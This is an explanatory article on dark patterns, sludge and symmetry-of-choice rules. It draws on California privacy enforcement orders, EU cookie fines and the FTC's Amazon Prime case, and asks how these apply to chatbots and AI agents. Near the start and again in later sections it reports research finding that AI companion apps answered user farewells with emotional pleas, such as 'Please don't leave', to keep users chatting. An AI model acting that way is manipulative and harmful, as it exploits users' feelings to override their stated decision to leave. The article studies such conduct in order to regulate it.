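# Defining manipulation by AI chatbots and agents through friction and choice-architecture standards

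## What are friction, choice architecture and dark patterns?

A dark pattern is a design in a website or app that subverts or impairs a user's choice, for example by hiding the button that refuses an offer. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010, and consumer and privacy regulators have since written rules and brought cases based on it. Most of those rules concern screens and buttons. It is less clear how far they can apply to chatbots, which people use mainly through conversation, or to AI agents, which browse, buy and cancel on a user's behalf.

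In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over its Prime membership. According to the complaint, as summarised in Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Alleges Amazon Prime Subscription and Cancellation Screens Violate Federal Law*, joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process. Another case comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in six popular apps, chat for a few turns and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with an emotional tactic to delay the exit. One illustration they give is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

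The Prime subscriber has to do extra work to leave, while the companion's user can still close the app with one tap. Yet both meet resistance just after deciding to go. What, if anything, makes both cases manipulation?

### Choice architecture, nudges and sludge

The term "choice architecture" comes from behavioural economics. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call anyone who creates the environment in which other people decide a "choice architect". Choice architecture is how that environment is arranged, including the order of the options, the defaults, the wording and the effort each option takes.

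Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein open their 2008 book *Nudge* with *The Cafeteria*, which explains choice architecture through Carolyn, an invented school food director. She finds that where she puts a food affects how much of it children eat. She cannot avoid influencing them, because the food has to be in some order. If she chooses the order at random, some schools will end up with a less healthy one. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no design is neutral. If they are right, influencing a choice is not enough to make a design manipulative, because every ballot paper and enrolment form does that.

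Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding an option or significantly altering economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. A nudge can be unintentional. Thaler and Sunstein mention employers who pay staff every two weeks instead of monthly and may be surprised to find that people save more, because two months of the year include a third pay cheque.

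*Nudge, not sludge* (Thaler, 2018) uses the word "sludge" for the harmful relative of the nudge, activity that makes wise decisions harder. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler told a reporter that sludge has two defining marks, "friction and bad intentions". *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) instead defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, whether someone imposes it on purpose or out of cluelessness. Sunstein thinks deliberate sludge is morally worse, but that inadvertent sludge can be particularly harmful. Thaler and Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* together, therefore differ on whether intent belongs in the definition.

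Friction is the effort, time or discomfort involved in carrying out a choice. Sunstein writes that it can be excessive, insufficient or optimal. A phone company that offers a $200 rebate by post, knowing that many customers will never send the form, profits from friction. A prompt to confirm that you want to delete a file is also friction, and so are the cooling-off period that the FTC imposed on door-to-door sales in 1972 and a waiting period before someone can buy a gun. These steps protect people from their own haste or mistakes. *Sludge and transaction costs* adds privacy, security and the integrity of public programmes to the legitimate reasons for a little friction.

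The amount of friction is fairly easy to measure. Sunstein uses the example of TSA Precheck, a programme that lets enrolled travellers through airport security faster. If five million people use it four times a year and save 20 minutes each time, they save 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours, worth some $180 million at Sunstein's rate of $27 an hour. (His article gives 400 million hours and at least $1 billion, apparently because he mistook minutes for hours.) Governments now run such exercises on their own services, and OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws good-practice principles from ten of them. These calculations cannot settle whether a given amount of friction is too much, which Sunstein calls a normative question.

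Thaler has offered a way round this problem, at least for subscriptions. Chicago Booth's *Nudging for Good, Sludging for Evil* reports a speech in which he said that "it should be as easy to unsubscribe as to subscribe". This test can be applied without knowing the right number of clicks, by comparing a company's cancellation process with its own sign-up process.

### From Brignull's list to a shared vocabulary

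Brignull first defined dark patterns informally, as tricks that "make you do things that you didn't mean to". Brignull's website eventually listed 12 types. One is the roach motel, a situation that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. Another is confirmshaming, which makes people feel guilty for declining, as with a refusal button labelled "No, I like paying full price".

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) traces some of the other lists that soon appeared. Conti and Sobiesk produced a taxonomy of "malicious" interface techniques in the same year as Brignull's list. Later authors focused on specific domains, including video games, mobile apps and privacy settings, where Bösch and colleagues described forced registration. The 2019 team used software to examine about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns.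 Brignull, who now testifies as an expert witness, recommends the team's taxonomy for that work in deceptive.design's *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy* because it is practical and based on evidence.

The name of that website reflects a change of terms. Many researchers, including Brignull, now prefer "deceptive design". *Theorizing Deception* (2024) attributes this to concern about equating "dark" with "bad". But the newer term doesn't fit several of the listed designs, such as a pop-up that repeatedly asks users to switch on notifications, because they don't deceive anyone.

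Meanwhile, regulators were writing their own lists, often with new names for old patterns. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) collected ten taxonomies, five of them from regulators and other public bodies, and found 245 named patterns. They merged these into 64 types (the body of the paper counts 65) on three levels. The top level contains five general strategies: obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. The middle level describes the approach used, such as adding steps. The bottom level describes how the approach is carried out on screen, such as through a "privacy maze", which makes the user go through page after page to find a setting.

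Gray and colleagues define the top-level strategies to apply to any technology, including voice interfaces, so obstruction should carry over to chatbots. They expect software or a human inspector to be able to detect most bottom-level patterns. The privacy maze, which is one of these patterns, mostly will not carry over to chatbots, and researchers have begun to write separate lists for conversation.

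Some of the merged definitions are nearly instructions for measurement. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, defines "longer than necessary" as a pattern in which reaching a privacy control takes more steps than switching on the option that invades privacy. An inspector can check for this by counting steps, without knowing anything about the designer.

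The OECD's *Dark commercial patterns* (2022) uses a much broader working definition, because regulators in many countries had to be able to share it. It covers business practices that use elements of digital choice architecture, particularly in online interfaces, to "subvert or impair consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice". These practices often deceive, coerce or manipulate consumers, and are likely to cause them some harm, though the harm may be difficult or impossible to measure. Because the definition is based on choice architecture, it can cover obstacles that are not on a screen, such as having to telephone to cancel, and it would seem to cover conversations too.

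### Six attributes, and which of them can be counted

In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) use six attributes to describe what dark patterns across the literature have in common. They took five from the 2019 study and added the sixth, disparate treatment, to cover games. The first four in the table change the set of choices in front of the user, and the other two change the information the user receives. The last column gives an assessment of how far an inspector could check for each attribute by counting.

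| Attribute | What the design does | Example | Count or judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Puts unequal burdens on the options | A cookie banner with one "OK" button, and a refusal behind seven screens | Count steps and time; judge confusing or guilt-laden wording |
| Restrictive | Removes options the user should have | Online sign-up with no online way to cancel | Check whether the option exists; judge whether it ought to |
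| Disparate treatment | Disadvantages one group of users | A game that lets paying players skip its challenges | Compare what each group gets; judge whether the difference is unfair |
| Covert | Hides how the influence works | A decoy option that exists to make another look better | Mostly judgement, or an experiment |
| Deceptive | Creates false beliefs | A countdown timer that restarts when it runs out | Check plain claims against the facts; judge misleading hints and omissions |
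| Information hiding | Obscures or delays what the user needs to know | Extra charges that appear just before payment | Count the screens before the price appears; judge what the user needed |

Researchers can run some of these checks at scale. In the 2019 crawl, more than 40% of the countdown timers either reset when they expired or made no difference to the offer.

Counting clicks can miss asymmetry, even though asymmetry looks like the easiest attribute to count. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer classify confirmshaming as asymmetric because it attaches guilt to one option and not the other. But "yes" and "No, I like paying full price" can be buttons of the same size that each take one click, so the design would pass a click count. A companion chatbot's pleas for its user to stay put the same kind of burden on leaving, and De Freitas and colleagues describe the farewell as the social equivalent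 of the "close app" button. Any chatbot standard that relies on counting will need a unit other than clicks for this burden.

### Three ways to define manipulation

The same 2021 review compared 19 definitions of dark patterns from research, official reports and legislation. Eight included the designer's intent, and ten did not mention benefit or harm. Several did not fit the examples given with them. Brignull, for instance, defined dark patterns as tricks, but one of his examples, the confirmshaming button, does not usually hide what it is doing. These inconsistencies reflect three different ideas of what the test for a dark pattern should be.

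An interface standard, such as the "longer than necessary" pattern, judges a design by observable features such as steps, time, prominence or repeated requests. It is easy to apply, and a company can check its own product before anyone complains. But it catches only what its drafters thought to list, and the confirmshaming buttons show how easily it can miss a burden.

An effect test judges a design by what it does to people's choices. California's privacy law of 2020 covers interfaces with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice", and Gray and colleagues likewise describe dark patterns as impairing choice regardless of the designer's intent. Such a test can cover tricks nobody has seen before, but it needs a baseline, which is hard to define in Carolyn's cafeteria. One suggestion she receives is to arrange the food so that children pick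 what they would have chosen on their own, but it is hard to say what that would be, since their choices depend on the arrangement.

An intent-based definition depends on the influencer's aim or attitude. Examples include Brignull's 2013 description of an interface "carefully crafted to trick users" and Thaler's phrase "bad intentions". Slides for the Dutch regulator ACM (2023) list Brignull's phrase alongside competing definitions. The intent-based approach comes closest to how people ordinarily assign blame, but the OECD sees a practical difficulty. Companies run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to random groups of visitors, and keep the version that performs best, which is often a dark pattern. The designer may mean no harm, and if an algorithm does the optimising, there may be no human designer at all. The EU's Digital Services Act allows for this by covering distortion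 "either purposefully or in effect". Philosophers also disagree about manipulation, including whether it has to be hidden from its target.

The Amazon case can be assessed by interface, effect or intent. The click counts describe the interface. The FTC also charged that the process was "designed to deter" people from leaving, which is a claim about intent, and a figure for how many people gave up halfway would be evidence of effect. For the companion app, the three approaches give different results. The plea adds no clicks, but experiments can measure its effect, and De Freitas and colleagues found that such messages keep people in the chat after they have said goodbye. They also point out that the companies earn more when users stay, but this motive does not prove that anyone designed the plea to keep them there.

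### Persuading, standing in the way, choosing

The AI's role in the choice also matters. A chatbot may only persuade. Someone asks it which phone contract to take, it responds with arguments, a recommendation and perhaps some flattery, and the person decides. The number of steps is the same whatever the chatbot writes, so there is little for an interface standard to assess. An effect test is possible but awkward because a different conversation might have led to a different contract and, as in the cafeteria example, neither option is neutral.

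In the second position, the AI is part of the user's exit path, which is everything the user must do to leave, refuse or cancel after deciding to. Examples are a companion chatbot that responds when the user says goodbye and a customer-service bot that handles cancellations. Website rules are a much sounder model for a standard here, because the user has stated their choice. An inspector can record what happened between the request and its fulfilment without having to guess what the user really wanted.

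An AI agent may instead choose for the user. Thaler's own example of good choice architecture is satellite navigation, which suggests routes that the driver is free to ignore. An agent that has already paid for a hotel has gone further than suggesting one, and a user who disagrees has to undo the booking. Too little friction can then be the danger, and a confirmation step before payment is a protection worth keeping. The number of clicks also becomes a much weaker measure of the user's burden, since the agent does the clicking. Six screens may require no effort from the user, who may still never see a cheaper room that the agent passed over.

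## How does a symmetry-of-choice rule work?

California's privacy law has a rule similar to Thaler's rule of thumb that leaving a subscription should be as easy as joining. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people opt out, which means telling a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Section 7004 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, in the text that took effect on 1 January 2026, governs how a business must take these requests and how it may ask for consent.

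### What section 7004 requires

The path to the option that better protects privacy must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the option that protects it less. Each condition applies separately, so a refusal that takes the same number of steps as acceptance still breaks the rule if each step takes longer. The first draft of the rule mentioned only length. The California Privacy Protection Agency added difficulty and time to cover paths that have the same number of steps but place different burdens on the user, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2023).

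The rule sets no maximum number of steps. When the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed it in 2022, the agency explained that businesses have a motive to make opting in quick, so each company's opt-in process can serve as the standard for judging its opt-out process. The agency called this standard "measurable and clearly enforceable". It also avoids an argument about how many clicks are reasonable, because a company that offers one-click opt-in has shown that one click is feasible.

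The regulations give examples of designs that break the rule. A cookie banner with the options "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because refusing takes more steps than accepting. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails even though each takes one click, because users can't say no and the company will presumably ask again. A "yes" button that is larger or brighter than the "no" button also fails. Greenberg Traurig's *Revised and New CCPA Regulations Set to Take Effect* highlights this last example from the 2026 revision. Both options could take the same number of steps and the same time in that case, so an inspector has to check how the buttons look as well as count the steps.

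Section 7004 separately bans unnecessary burden or friction, regardless of how easy the opposite choice is. A business may not make people search through a privacy policy for the opt-out form, and it risks a violation if it makes them fill in duplicate forms or wait on a page for no reason. It must also test its methods to make sure they work and do not undermine the choice. Applying this ban requires someone to decide which friction is necessary. Elsewhere, the regulations allow a two-step process for online deletion requests, presumably because a mistaken deletion is hard to undo.

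If a company obtains consent through a dark pattern, the law treats it as never having had consent at all.

The 2022 proposal expressly prohibited wording that guilts or shames the consumer, and gave confirmshaming as an example. The agency deleted that example before it finished the rules in 2023, and section 7004 now doesn't mention guilt or shame. The section still has a general ban on interfering with choice, so a lawyer could argue that it covers a guilt-laden refusal button, but would have no listed example to cite. The same would be true if someone tried to apply the rule to a companion chatbot's plea to stay.

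### Intent, knowledge and the duty to test

Subsection (c) adopts the effect test from California's privacy statute. The company's intent is a factor, but it is not decisive. If a company did not mean to impair choice but knows that its interface does so and leaves it in place, the interface is still a dark pattern. During drafting, some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to limit the term "dark pattern" to deception. The agency declined because the statute defines dark patterns by their effect.

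It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that neither intended the effect nor knew about it. The definition depends only on effect, so it would seem to. But that reading would make the sentence about knowledge redundant, so a defence lawyer could argue that the sentence must set some minimum level of fault. The California Privacy Protection Agency has been cautious about a similar case. A business that knows about a broken link and does not fix it "may be in violation", and the agency wrote that this example does not create strict liability (liability without fault). Consumer Reports (2026) has asked for a firmer rule, under which a business that fails to fix broken links within a reasonable time is in violation.

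The duty to test makes ignorance a weaker excuse. A company that tests its opt-out will usually learn if it is broken, and failing to test is itself a breach. The California Privacy Protection Agency, for example, fined the menswear retailer Todd Snyder $345,178 in a case that involved a broken opt-out. For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who clicked a link to set their cookie preferences saw a banner that "instantaneously disappeared", according to the order quoted in Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif. Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The agency did not need to show that anyone at the company had noticed. It wrote that Todd Snyder "would have known" if it had monitored its website. Inside Privacy's *Clothing Retailer Todd Snyder, Inc. Settles CPPA Allegations* recounts that the company had relied on outside privacy tools without checking that they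 worked. The company had also demanded government identification from people who only wanted to opt out, as Baker Botts' *California Privacy Protection Agency Enters Stipulated Final Order Regarding DSAR* discusses.

### Counting Honda's clicks

*In the Matter of American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2025) contains the California Privacy Protection Agency's most explicit step count. The cookie tool on Honda's websites had advertising cookies on by default. Turning them off took two clicks, first on a toggle and then on "Confirm My Choices". A visitor who came back after opting out could turn the cookies on again and close the tool with one click on "Allow All".

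- Steps to opt out: toggle + confirm = 2
- Steps to opt back in: "Allow All" = 1
- Difference: 2 − 1 = 1, so the choice is not symmetrical

Honda agreed to add a "Reject All" button, so rejecting takes one step, the same as accepting. It also had to get a user-experience designer to evaluate its request methods, using tests such as A/B testing, and recommend ways to make them easy to use and not confusing.

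Some lawyers thought this was excessive. K&L Gates' *CPPA Announces Enforcement Action Against Automaker* (2025) describes the agency's reading of symmetry as "quite rigid", and a commentator in the National Law Review called the comparison of two clicks with one "absurd". The commentator added that anyone who wants to opt back in must first reopen the cookie tool, which is arguably another click.

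The click that opens the tool can change the result. Suppose the tool opens by itself on a first visit but takes one click to reopen later. Opting out and opting back in then take two clicks each. If the visitor has to open the tool both times, opting out takes three clicks and opting back in takes two. The agency avoided this problem by counting only the clicks inside the tool. In one respect, though, its count was the most favourable to Honda. Performance and functional cookies were also on by default, and if each type had its own toggle, refusing all three types would have taken four clicks, against one for "Allow All".

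Most of Honda's $632,500 fine was unrelated to the cookie tool. The order attributes $382,500 to the company's handling of 153 opt-out and similar requests, or $2,500 each. In most of these cases, Honda had asked for more information than it needed. The order does not divide the remaining $250,000 between the cookie tool and Honda's other alleged violations, such as its failure to produce contracts with advertising companies, so the fine for the cookie tool alone is unknown. Honda settled without admitting liability, and the Todd Snyder, Tractor Supply, PlayOn and Ford cases also ended in settlements, so these orders show how the agency interprets its rules but not whether a court would agree.

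### From clicks to seconds

Since section 7004 also covers time, it would help to know how long a step takes. One standard method of estimating this is the keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980. An analyst breaks a task into small physical and mental operations and adds up a typical time for each. Their typical values include:

- 1.1 seconds to point at something with a mouse
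- 0.2 seconds to press a key or mouse button
- 0.4 seconds to move a hand between mouse and keyboard
- 1.35 seconds to prepare mentally for the next action

A click that needs a moment's thought therefore takes 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.65 seconds. On this estimate, opting out with Honda's tool took 5.3 seconds and opting back in took 2.65. Opting out took both more steps and more time, but an option with fewer steps can take longer. The table compares Honda's tool with three invented designs.

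| Design | Steps to refuse / accept | Seconds to refuse / accept | Refusing is worse by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda's cookie tool | 2 / 1 | 5.3 / 2.65 | Steps and time |
| One click either way, but refusing brings up a ten-second "processing" screen | 1 / 1 | 12.65 / 2.65 | Time only |
| An eight-field form to refuse, one button to accept | 1 / 1, if a form is one step | 36.15 / 2.65 | Time only |
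| Two clicks to refuse, a typed email address to accept | 2 / 1 | 5.3 / 6.75 | Steps only |

The form in the third row resembles Honda's privacy request form, which had at least eight compulsory fields. If each of eight fields takes 12 characters, typing all 96 at 0.2 seconds each takes 19.2 seconds. Thinking about each field adds 10.8 seconds in total, tabbing between them adds 1.4, and getting into the form and submitting it adds 4.75. Refusing then takes almost 14 times as long as accepting, although a lenient inspector could count each as one step. In the fourth row, accepting means moving a hand to the keyboard, thinking briefly, typing a 24-character address and pressing Enter.

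Section 7004 appears to prohibit all four designs. This is reasonable for the first three but a little odd for the last, where the person who refuses finishes sooner. However, the regulations' example compares the number of steps, so refusing can be quicker and still fail that test if it takes more steps.

The times are probably too low for real websites. Card, Moran and Newell designed the model for practised users who make no mistakes, whereas website visitors have to read the options and may hesitate. The model also does little to measure how difficult a choice is. In one example from the regulations, a "Yes" and a "No" button appear next to the words "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information". Each button takes the same time to click, but the double negative makes it hard to know which one to click to refuse. A difference of 2.65 seconds is worth regulating only if it affects what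 people do, which researchers have tested in experiments on cookie banners.

### Steps after the last step

Comparing clicks would mostly have missed the problems in the agency's later orders. Ford's customers could opt out through an online form, but after clicking "submit" they saw a page headed "One More Step!" with instructions to find an email from Ford and click a button to confirm the request. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of Ford Motor Company* (2026), Ford treated unconfirmed requests as expired, and so failed to process dozens of requests on time. The agency accepted that Ford had not intended to demand verification but found that the email step created unnecessary friction, and Ford paid $375,703.

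The legal charge fell under a separate part of the regulations, not the symmetry rule. That part forbids businesses from requiring people to verify their identity before opting out, but allows verification before businesses disclose, correct or delete someone's data. The California Privacy Protection Agency had explained in the Honda case that an impostor who gets hold of another person's data can do harm, while one who opts that person out of data sales does little or none. The same confirmation email can therefore be protective friction for a deletion request and an obstacle for an opt-out, so an inspector needs to know what the step protects against.

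In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026), the agency's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, compared Ford's extra step to extra steps at an online checkout, which can put customers off buying. The comparison is useful because companies work hard to remove checkout steps, so they have some idea of how much an extra one reduces sales.

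Tractor Supply, a chain of shops for farmers and other rural customers, had a short process for opting out of the sale of personal information. Visitors followed a link at the bottom of its website and submitted a form. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of Tractor Supply Company* (2025) describes how submitting the form had no effect on the site's advertising trackers. The agency fined the company $1.35 million for this and other failings, including a privacy policy that left out most of the required information. Counting the steps in the form would not have revealed the problem with the trackers, so an inspector also has to check whether the data actually stops flowing after a request.

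PlayOn Sports sells digital tickets for high-school games, dances and plays, and its website gave people no way to refuse tracking. Its banner had a single button, "Agree", and on phones the banner covered the part of the screen needed to use a ticket. *In the Matter of 2080 Media, Inc. d/b/a PlayOn Sports* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) found that people had to accept tracking before they could redeem the ticket. PlayOn did take opt-out requests by telephone and email, but *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights* (Burstein, Hutnik and Donahue, 2026) notes that it did not apply them to the trackers on its websites and instead referred people to the advertising industry's own opt-out tools. The agency fined PlayOn $1.10 million. In the agency's *Youth Sports Media Company to Pay $1.10 Million Fine* (2026), Macko stressed that businesses must offer lawful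 ways to opt out, "particularly with captive audiences". An "Agree" button is more coercive at the door of a prom than on a shopping site because the student can't easily take their business elsewhere.

### The European version

The EU had a similar rule before California did. Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Cookie banners raise a slightly different issue, because the visitor has not yet agreed to anything and is choosing between accepting and refusing.

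In January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users of google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could accept all cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The CNIL reasoned that consent is not free if refusing is harder than accepting, since people who want to get to a website quickly will tend to accept. Facebook's button for refusing was on a second screen and was confusingly labeled "Accept Cookies". The companies had three months to make refusing as simple as accepting, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. In December 2022, the CNIL fined Microsoft €60 million over its search engine Bing, where refusing took two clicks and accepting took one, as in Honda's cookie tool.

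The fines were far larger than California's, but the main difference is what happens when a visitor clicks nothing. Under EU rules, a website generally needs consent before it places advertising cookies, so a visitor who ignores the banner should not be tracked. California requires opt-in consent to the sale of data only for people under 16. For everyone else, tracking can begin immediately and continue until they opt out.

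### What if there is no banner?

One objection is that, because of this difference, a rule meant to make refusing easier could reward businesses that never ask for consent. A Californian business that worries its banner makes accepting easier than refusing can remove the banner. Tracking then continues by default, and there is no "Accept All" button to compare with the steps for refusing. The 2026 text's example comparing opt-out and opt-in steps applies where the business offers a link for learning more about opting in, so without such a link, that comparison may not be available either.

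The objection has some force, but a business that removes the banner must still let people refuse. If it sells or shares personal information, it must generally post an opt-out link, and the ban on unnecessary friction applies even if there is no opt-in path. The business must also honour opt-out preference signals, which are browser settings, such as the Global Privacy Control, that send every website a person visits a request not to sell or share their data. Someone who has turned on the signal can opt out of each new site without clicking anything, which is better than even the fairest banner. The agency enforces this duty, and both Tractor Supply and PlayOn had failed to recognise the signals.

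An opt-out setting or link helps only people who know about it or notice it. A banner shows the choice to every visitor, including those who have never heard of the CCPA. A symmetry rule can make an existing pair of options fairer, but a separate rule has to guarantee that people can refuse and that they learn they can.

### What is a step, and where does the path begin?

For opt-outs, section 7004 counts the steps from when a person clicks the "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link until the request is complete. This makes different websites comparable, but it leaves out the effort of finding the link. Other provisions partly address this by requiring the link to be about as large and noticeable as similar links nearby, and by barring businesses from making people scroll through a policy to find the form after they click it.

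The end of the path is harder to define. Ford's customers might reasonably have thought they were finished when they clicked "submit", and Tractor Supply's customers couldn't see that their requests had no effect on the trackers. If "complete" means only that the person has sent the form, both companies' paths look shorter than they were. It would make more sense to end the count when the company has done what the person asked, even though an inspector would then need to check the company's systems as well as what appears on the screen.

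The regulations do not define a step. The Honda order uses "steps" and "clicks" interchangeably, which works for a tool with two buttons. Ford's process is harder to count. Filling in the form, passing a test to prove that you are not a robot, clicking "submit" and confirming by email could be four steps. An inspector who counted every field, or counted opening the inbox and finding the message separately, would get a much higher number. A company could also lower its count by merging several pages into one long form, without saving the user much work. Using the same unit for both paths prevents some of these tricks, and estimating how long each path takes can expose others.

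Some requests that section 7004 already covers can't be measured in clicks. If a business requires people to opt out by telephone, it must make sure that whoever answers has the knowledge and ability to process the request. The phrase "methods for submitting" requests is broad enough that it probably covers customer-service chatbots too. An inspector could time the call or chat, but to count steps, they would have to decide whether a step is a question the customer must answer, a transfer to someone else, or each time the customer must repeat the request.

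## Can a court decide a case by counting clicks?

The California Privacy Protection Agency could compare Honda's two clicks to refuse with its one click to accept because state rules call for that comparison. The federal law behind the FTC's case against Amazon does not. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The FTC counted the pages and clicks it took to cancel Amazon Prime, but that count alone could not show whether the process was simple. In September 2025 a federal judge left that question to a jury, and the parties settled eight days later, before a jury decided it.

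### Through "Iliad" page by page

Amazon's internal name for its online cancellation process was Iliad. Judge John Chun describes it in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), which dealt with both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. A member first had to find a button labelled "End Membership". Clicking it did not end the membership. It opened the first of three pages:

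1. The marketing page had a button that read "Cancel My Benefits" (at other times "Cancel My Membership" or "End My Benefits"). This button did not cancel anything either, and led to the next page.
2. The offer page suggested other payment plans, a student membership and a membership for people on government assistance. To go on, the member had to click "Continue to Cancel".
3. The cancel page had a button such as "End on October 19, 2021", which finally ended the membership.

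Members had to confirm their decision three times after clicking "End Membership". In its complaint, the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The extra page and clicks presumably come from the route into Iliad, and the fifteen options are probably everything a member could choose along the way. As with Honda's cookie tool, the total depends on where the count begins. In his order, Judge Chun mentioned the three confirmations but not the FTC's totals.

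Amazon later changed the process twice, and only the second change affected the number of clicks. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, the company renamed the marketing page's button "Continue to Cancel" so that customers would not expect it to cancel immediately. The new label, which reached US customers in October 2022, made the process easier to understand. In March 2023, in response to regulators, Amazon dropped the offer page in the United States and shortened the cancel page.

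### What does "simple" mean?

ROSCA covers sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement. A subscription that renews until the customer cancels is a common example. The seller must clearly disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Amazon argued that the law did not apply to Prime, since customers join by clicking a button. Judge Chun disagreed, because Amazon keeps billing members who do nothing.

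The statute does not define "simple". The FTC proposed "easy", and Amazon proposed "readily understood or performed". The judge adopted Amazon's definition, citing a 2010 Merriam-Webster dictionary for the word's plain meaning that year, and asked whether a reasonable consumer would understand Iliad to be simple.

The number of clicks is some evidence of how readily people can perform a task, but much weaker evidence of how readily they can understand it. Six clearly labelled clicks might be simple where two misleading ones would not be. The definition also does not cover the sign-up process, so the one or two clicks it took to join Prime could not serve as the benchmark for leaving.

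Amazon also argued that ROSCA was unconstitutionally vague because no court had explained what "simple mechanisms" meant, so the company could only guess. Judge Chun replied that many statutes have some inherent vagueness, and pointed out that Amazon had itself called the law "facially clear" earlier in the case. A maximum number of clicks would have given Amazon more certainty, but companies could then have stayed within the limit while making every page confusing.

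### The evidence for and against Iliad

A judge can grant summary judgment, which decides an issue without a trial, only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The FTC and Amazon each had enough evidence on whether Iliad was simple to prevent summary judgment on that issue.

The FTC relied partly on Iliad's design, with its three confirmations and its "End Membership" button that did not end the membership. It also had data showing that many people who entered Iliad and failed to cancel had not clicked a button to keep their membership and used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Some had just gone to another web page. If Iliad had reminded these people why they liked Prime, more of them would probably have used it afterwards. It seems likelier that they gave up or thought they had finished, although a few may have been saving their free delivery for a later purchase.

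Amazon presented evidence that consumers can readily find, understand and complete its cancellation process, Iliad, and that other digital subscriptions have similar processes. The similarity is relevant to whether people understand Iliad, since a familiar process is easier to follow. But it is a weaker defense than it looks, because if most subscription companies make it hard to leave, any one of them can point to the rest. The evidence that people can complete the process also doesn't contradict the 90-day data, since people may abandon a task they could finish if they tried.

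Amazon also argued that members did not have to use Iliad. They could cancel by telephone, online chat, email or the customer-service help page, and Amazon said one simple method was enough, even if others were not simple. The FTC answered that members very rarely used these alternatives. Judge Chun thought this was relevant to whether the alternatives were simple, because people cannot readily understand a method they do not know exists. He left this question to a jury too. On his reasoning, a company with a six-page cancellation process could not necessarily defend it by pointing to a quick chatbot that few customers find.

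### Where intent came in

The FTC also had an internal Amazon document that described Iliad's goal as improving the company's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel their membership". Judge Chun included it in the evidence from which a jury could find that Iliad was not simple, although a company's goal does not itself show that its process is hard to use. Intent is similarly a factor in California's privacy rules, but not a decisive one.

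Knowledge mattered more to the penalties, because a court can impose civil penalties under ROSCA only if it finds that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful. The judge again cited the document about Iliad's goal, along with an employee's statement that Amazon had known since 2015 that customers found the sign-up process "deceiving". Amazon's employees testified that they believed the company was complying with the law, and the judge left this dispute for trial.

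The FTC had also sued three executives. It had to show that each one took part in the unlawful practices or had authority over them, and knew about the misrepresentations or was recklessly indifferent to them. It did not have to show intent to defraud customers. Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani had run Prime and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems, so Judge Chun held them personally liable for whatever violations the FTC could establish against Amazon. He left the case against Russell Grandinetti for trial. Grandinetti had received a 2019 memo reporting that people who tried to cancel "struggled with the process (how, where, and when)", but he did not directly oversee Prime until 2021.

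Amazon also raised a free-speech defence, arguing that the FTC was using ROSCA to stop it from persuading customers with truthful words. The judge rejected this because ROSCA regulates conduct, namely how companies sell things online, and any burden on speech is incidental. A company could make a stronger version of this argument about a companion chatbot, because the chatbot's messages urging users to stay consist entirely of words.

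### What the judge ruled and what Amazon settled

The FTC's one outright win on Amazon's conduct concerned when Amazon showed customers Prime's terms, not how they cancelled. ROSCA requires a company to disclose its terms before it obtains a customer's payment details. Amazon took those details, or used details it already had, before it showed the terms, and Judge Chun held that no reasonable jury could find for Amazon. This requirement is a good example of an interface standard because anyone can check the sequence against screenshots, without any dispute over the meaning of "simple".

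The FTC announced the settlement with Amazon, Lindsay and Ghani on 25 September 2025. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each. The table compares the settlement with the judge's ruling.

| Issue | The judge's ruling | The settlement |
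|---|---|---|
| Does ROSCA cover Prime? | Yes | Nothing further |
| Did Amazon disclose the terms before taking payment details? | No, which broke the law | Amazon must clearly disclose cost, charge dates, renewal and how to cancel during sign-up |
| Were the disclosures clear and conspicuous? | Left for trial | Covered by the same term |
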